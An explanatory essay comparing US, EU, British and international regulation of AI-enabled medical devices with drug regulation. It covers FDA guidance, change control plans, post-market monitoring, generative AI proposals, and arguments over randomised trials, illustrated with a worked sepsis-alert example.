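The FDA normally expects at least one randomised trial for a new drug, but it seldom requires one before a company sells an AI-enabled device. Since 2025 it has published several documents on how companies should test, update and monitor AI software. European, British and international regulators have their own plans, none of which would make a randomised trial the general rule.

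### What FDA asks for before sale

FDA's main proposals are in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the document on a second-tier list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, but that finalising it had become a top priority for the next 12 months.

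In the draft's appendix on validation, FDA lists the kinds of study a company might use, including laboratory tests, a literature review, a study of diagnostic accuracy, a reader study and a study of patient outcomes, which could be a randomised trial. The choice depends on what the software does. If it measures something that doctors already measure in another way, the company may only need to show that its results are accurate and repeatable. For software that helps doctors interpret scans, the main evidence is usually a reader study. For a device that treats patients, FDA mentions randomising some of them to a sham version, where that is ethical and feasible.

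Many of the recommendations would be familiar to a drug company. The developer should fix the protocol, sample size and analysis in advance, even if the records already exist, and should not adjust the model after seeing the test results. The developer should also report results separately by sex, age, race, hospital and type of equipment.

It should also allow for chance. Suppose the goal is to detect at least 88% of cancers, and the software finds 180 of 200, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 93%, so the software has not met the goal. With the same 90% result, the company would need roughly 1,000 cancers to bring the lower limit up to 88%. If the 200 images came from only 50 patients, the interval should be even wider, because images from one person tend to resemble each other.

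Studies of AI software differ from drug studies mainly in what they measure. For a diagnostic device, FDA treats accuracy as the key result, and the company does not normally have to show that patients live longer or feel better. An AI-enabled device can gain 510(k) clearance by comparison with a device that has no AI, if it meets the usual conditions for equivalence.

### How a pre-approved update works

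FDA's device rules assume that a product will stay much the same after it goes on sale. A significant change normally needs a new 510(k) submission or, for a device with premarket approval, a supplement. Companies that frequently retrain their models would have to apply repeatedly.

In 2022 Congress allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. FDA has since issued final guidance on these plans for AI (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). A plan has three parts: the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describing an earlier version of the guidance).

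Suppose a company sells software that finds lung cancers on scans from two makes of scanner:

1. It plans to retrain the model on scans from a third make.
2. It commits to testing the new version on 1,000 scans that the model has never seen, and sets the minimum sensitivity and specificity.
3. It considers what could go wrong, such as more false alarms on the original scanners, and adds a test for that.
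4. FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. If the new version passes, the company releases it and informs users without a new submission. If it fails, the company cannot release it under the plan.

The plan would not cover an update to detect a different disease. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance applies to all three routes to market and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission. The Congressional Research Service explains that the law also requires a device with premarket approval to remain safe and effective after the change.

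If each version of the software may be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five permitted updates could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed would prevent this.

Drug companies can agree with FDA in advance on how they will test a manufacturing change, but a different active ingredient makes a new drug. Software companies have more freedom to change their products. A change control plan can preserve the accuracy FDA originally accepted, but if no one has shown that the device helps patients, a successful update doesn't show that it does.

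### Monitoring after sale

An AI device's accuracy can fall even when its software isn't updated, because patients, scanners and record-keeping change. Under FDA's 2025 draft guidance, companies should monitor performance, but FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission unless the rules for that type of device include one. It can require a plan as a special control for a De Novo device or as a condition of premarket approval.

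In September 2025 FDA asked the public how companies and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in practice. According to Yoo and Bailey, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the questions covered measures of safety and effectiveness, sources of data, signs that should trigger a closer look, and how people use the software. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. Congress separately told FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor AI devices in use.

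One hospital may have too few patients to notice that the software's performance has declined. Suppose the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. A hospital with 20 cases a year would expect it to find 16 instead of 18, a difference that chance could easily produce. Across 50 such hospitals, it would find 800 cases instead of 900, and the fall would be obvious. Someone therefore has to pool the hospitals' results and keep confirming which patients had the disease. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive, a trade news site, that it is often unclear whose job this is.

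### Software outside the device rules

Developers of some software do not have to give FDA any evidence, because since 2016 US law has excluded certain wellness tools and certain decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a device. To be excluded, decision-support software must, among other things, let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

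In January 2026, FDA changed two guidance documents without prior announcement to exempt some additional wellness features and decision-support tools (MedTech Dive, 2026). The Congressional Research Service describes the approach as somewhat deregulatory.

The independent review condition requires only that a professional be able to check a recommendation, and a busy doctor may accept one without checking it. The boundary also affects what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises them, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work.

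### FDA's ideas for generative AI

Generative AI is harder to test than software that gives a score, because users can ask it almost anything and it may answer the same question differently each time. FDA's outside advisers on digital health discussed generative AI in 2024 and its use in mental health devices in 2025. By September 2026 FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices, none of them generative.

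In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither final nor draft guidance, but FDA intends to draft guidance by September 2027. It grades risk by how independently the software acts, from offering information to acting alone, and by how much harm a wrong answer could do.

FDA is considering a form of testing modelled on the way doctors qualify. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. The software would first take standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and safe behaviour, and the company would then confirm the results in a clinical setting. The company might use stored patient records, ask clinicians to judge the answers, or run the software in "shadow" mode, where it works on live patients' data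 but nobody acts on its output. FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective clinical study.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports matching evidence to risk but warns against sharp boundaries between categories. If describing a product slightly differently greatly reduced the evidence required, companies would design products to fall just within the less demanding category. The Chamber, whose members include device and AI companies, also prefers tests of specific tasks to a general test of "competency". It has a point, because a model could pass a medical exam and still fail to send the right patients to hospital.

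FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Accelerated approval of drugs involves a similar trade, but the drug company normally has to confirm the benefit later. The monitoring methods in the paper include repeating the standard tests and having clinicians review samples of the output. These could show that the software had got worse, but without a comparison group they could not show that it had ever helped patients. Lenz (2026) doubts in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA will make the trade. She writes that its guidance already allows something similar for other devices, but that the device centre has been reluctant to do it.

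A pilot programme called TEMPO goes further by letting companies collect real-world data on digital health products without first obtaining FDA authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent. Many people with anxiety or depression improve over time anyway, so Limbic's data can show a benefit only if they include a fair comparison group.

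### Europe, Britain and the international draft

Under the EU's device regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the lower of two medium-risk classes, so a notified body must check it. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The manufacturer's clinical evaluation must match the risk, but the law does not specify a randomised trial.

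The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI medical devices that a notified body must assess as high-risk, and adds duties on training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. As passed, the Act would apply these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, and a month later it proposed exempting medical devices from most of the direct requirements. Even if applied in full, the Act mainly regulates how companies build and control AI systems, and does not require proof that patients fare better.

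*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (Fraser, 2026) reports that Prof. Valmed, a medical language model, received an EU CE mark in class IIb in 2025. It answers clinical questions from a curated set of guidelines and papers. In a later study, it did no better than a general language model at suggesting rare rheumatological diagnoses. Fraser, a cardiologist, complains that regulators have given too little guidance on how to evaluate such products clinically.

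In Great Britain, manufacturers can still sell some software as class I, certifying it themselves without an outside check, even though the EU would put it in a higher class. MHRA plans to move much of this software into higher classes. Since 2024 it has also run AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work out how to test difficult products. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. At a conference in October 2026, British and American officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

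National regulators also work together through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) covers AI-enabled devices from design to withdrawal. The draft is not binding and sets no standard of evidence for approval. The forum lists risks from how people use AI, such as relying on it too much, ignoring its alerts and losing clinical skills. It warns that these may develop over time and escape detection in early testing. A short randomised trial could miss them for the same reason.

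### The US standards side by side

| | New drug | AI device with 510(k) clearance | Novel AI device (De Novo or premarket approval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Substantial evidence of effectiveness, and adequate safety tests | Substantial equivalence to a device already on the market | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Usual design | Randomised trial | Retrospective accuracy test or reader study, if there is any clinical study | Accuracy test or reader study; sometimes a trial |
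| Comparator | Placebo, another treatment or ordinary care | An earlier device, clinicians or a fixed target | Clinicians, ordinary care or a fixed target |
| Endpoint | Survival, symptoms or daily function, or an accepted substitute such as blood pressure | Sensitivity, specificity or a similar measure | Usually accuracy; patient outcomes for some devices that treat |
| Changes after approval | A new use needs substantial evidence; a new active ingredient makes a new drug | Significant changes need a new submission unless a change control plan covers them | The same, or a supplement for a device with premarket approval |
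| Follow-up | Safety reports, and sometimes further trials or studies | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions; FDA seldom requires a monitoring plan | The same reports; FDA can require a monitoring plan |

### The case for trials like those for drugs

An alert that leads a doctor to give antibiotics exposes the patient to their benefits and harms, so it seems odd to demand a trial of the antibiotic but not of the alert. Companies can reply that the doctor still decides, but that protects patients only if doctors can tell good advice from bad, and clinicians in the Kenyan trial often failed to act on good advice. A better reply is that blood tests and scanners also change treatment, and regulators have rarely demanded outcome trials for them. Anyone who wants trials of AI only because it changes treatment should want them for many other tests too.

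Errors in software can also spread widely. Suppose 500 hospitals use the same sepsis model, each with 20,000 stays a year, and 7% of stays involve sepsis. If an update lowers sensitivity from 60% to 55%, the model will miss 35,000 more cases a year. The company could reverse the update within hours, an advantage over a drug with a hidden side effect, but it has to notice the problem first. A trial before the original sale would not have caught this error, so the danger of widespread errors is a stronger argument for controlling updates and monitoring results than for requiring such a trial.

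The most persuasive argument is that accuracy is a surrogate, a measure used in place of the outcomes that matter to patients. Drug regulators accept some surrogates. They accept blood pressure, for example, because many trials have shown that lowering it prevents strokes. Accuracy can sometimes meet the same standard. If trials have shown that a treatment works, and the software finds more patients like those in the trials, more patients should benefit.

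But the software may find people with much milder disease, who gain less from treatment. Measuring accuracy alone cannot show whether this is true of the extra cancers found in MASAI.

### The case against

Software changes so fast that a company may replace the version in a trial before the trial ends. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want more trials, accept that this discourages companies from running them. But not every version needs its own trial. Once a trial has shown that acting on a type of alert helps patients, the company could test later versions on the same stored cases. FDA uses similar reasoning to approve generic drugs. It asks for evidence that the generic delivers the same ingredient to the body in the same way, rather than a new trial of outcomes. With software, this approach fails if the new version flags different kinds of patients or staff respond to it differently.

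Opponents of trials also point out that researchers can measure the software's accuracy without randomising patients. That is enough when accuracy is the only question, but not when the benefit depends on what doctors do with its output.

Many tools carry little risk, and Fraser agrees with industry that the evidence required should be proportionate to the risk. But risk can be hard to judge correctly. Software that sorts scans by urgency could cause a fatal delay if it puts a patient with bleeding in the brain at the back of the queue, yet it may look harmless because a radiologist will eventually read every scan.

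Trials also add cost and delay. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown a benefit, so a company that runs a trial takes on a cost and a risk that its competitors avoid. Delay can also harm patients. If software would prevent 500 deaths a year, a two-year wait could lead to 1,000 avoidable deaths. But delaying software that does nothing causes no deaths and saves hospitals money.

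A randomised roll-out would reduce both problems. Few health services can install software everywhere at once, so they could choose at random which hospitals get it first. With 40 hospitals, ten might start every three months, and researchers would compare those using the software with those still waiting in the same period. Routine records could supply the outcomes, as they did in TRICORDER. The comparison ends when the last hospital starts, so the design is poor at detecting slow effects such as a loss of skill. It also needs hospitals willing to wait, which may be hard to find once any hospital can buy the software.

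### Proposals in between

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages, borrowed from drug development:

| Stage | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Before clearance | Retrospective tests on varied, representative data, with results for different groups of patients |
| Around the time of clearance | A prospective study of at least 500 people in ordinary care, covering safety and ease of use |
| After clearance | A trial at several centres with at least 2,000 people, measuring patient outcomes |

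This sequence would let useful products reach patients before the longest trial ended. Unlike the rules for most drugs, it would allow sale before anyone had measured the effect on patients. It therefore depends on companies finishing the last trial and on FDA acting if the result is bad. The proposal does not explain what would happen to a device whose trial was late or negative.

The proposed sample sizes are also too uniform. Abulibdeh and colleagues defend the threshold of 500 by noting that most existing trials fall below it, but that does not show that 500 is enough. At the rates seen in MASAI, a trial of 2,000 women would produce about two interval cancers in each group, too few to show whether AI changed the rate. For a common outcome such as pain, 2,000 people might be more than enough. A better rule would require each trial to be large enough to detect a worthwhile effect.

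The CORE-MD consortium, a European research group whose work Fraser cites, would use a risk score to decide how much evidence AI software needs. The score reflects how well established the link is between the software's output and the patient's condition, how well the software performs technically, and how much clinical care depends on it. Software with a high score would need extensive clinical studies before approval, while the company could gather more of the evidence after approval if the score was low. This suits the variety of AI software better than a single rule would, but companies have an interest in scoring their own products low, so someone independent would need to check the scores.

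Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has suggested separate legislation for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that such models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. These hospitals can test a model on the patients it will serve, which matters because performance varies widely between sites. But they would be judging their own product, so they too would need outside scrutiny.

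### A sepsis alert under each standard

Suppose a company has a new model that scores every hospital patient for sepsis several times a day. The company might first argue that the model is decision support and not a device, but that would be difficult if the model combined dozens of measurements in a way that a nurse could not review before acting.

For 510(k) clearance, the company needs a predicate, and it could use Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, a sepsis prediction tool that FDA authorised through the De Novo route in 2024. The company could test its model on stored records and compare its accuracy with the predicate's. As with the original Epic model, the result would depend heavily on whether the company counted scores produced after doctors had begun to investigate or treat sepsis. A reviewer who did not ask about timing could clear an alert that mostly flagged patients whom doctors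 already suspected of having sepsis.

If the model worked in a new way, for example by using a language model to read nurses' notes, it might need De Novo classification. FDA could then require prospective testing and a monitoring plan as special controls. A few months in shadow mode would show how the model performed on live data, with their gaps and delays, but not how staff would respond to its alerts.

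A change control plan could let each hospital tune the sepsis model to its own patients. The plan would have to account for the alert's effects, because when an alert helps prevent sepsis, it looks like a false alarm in the records. Automatically retraining the model to avoid these apparent false alarms could make a useful alert worse.

In the EU, the sepsis alert would be in class III if the notified body thought a wrong score could lead to death, and in class IIb otherwise. A missed case of sepsis can plainly lead to death, but the manufacturer might argue that ordinary care continues whatever the score. Class III would normally require a clinical investigation, though not necessarily a randomised one.

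Under the three-stage proposal, a prospective study of 500 hospital stays would include about 35 with sepsis. If the model caught 21 of them, its sensitivity would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 74%. The later trial of 2,000 stays would include about 140 sepsis cases. If 12% of these patients died without the alert and 10% with it, we would expect about eight deaths in the group without the alert and seven in the group with it, far too few to detect this difference.

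A standard like the one for drugs would require evidence that the alert improves patients' outcomes. If a trial counted deaths among all patients, not only those with sepsis, and 1% of patients without sepsis died, the alert would lower the overall death rate from 1.77% to 1.63%. The trial would need about 270,000 hospital stays to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if researchers randomised wards instead of patients.

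A trial that large may be feasible even for a start-up, since the study of Epic's second version was almost as large. Hospitals that already plan to install an alert could run such a trial as a randomised roll-out. They would also need to measure antibiotic use, since an alert that saves some patients may lead doctors to treat many others who never had sepsis.
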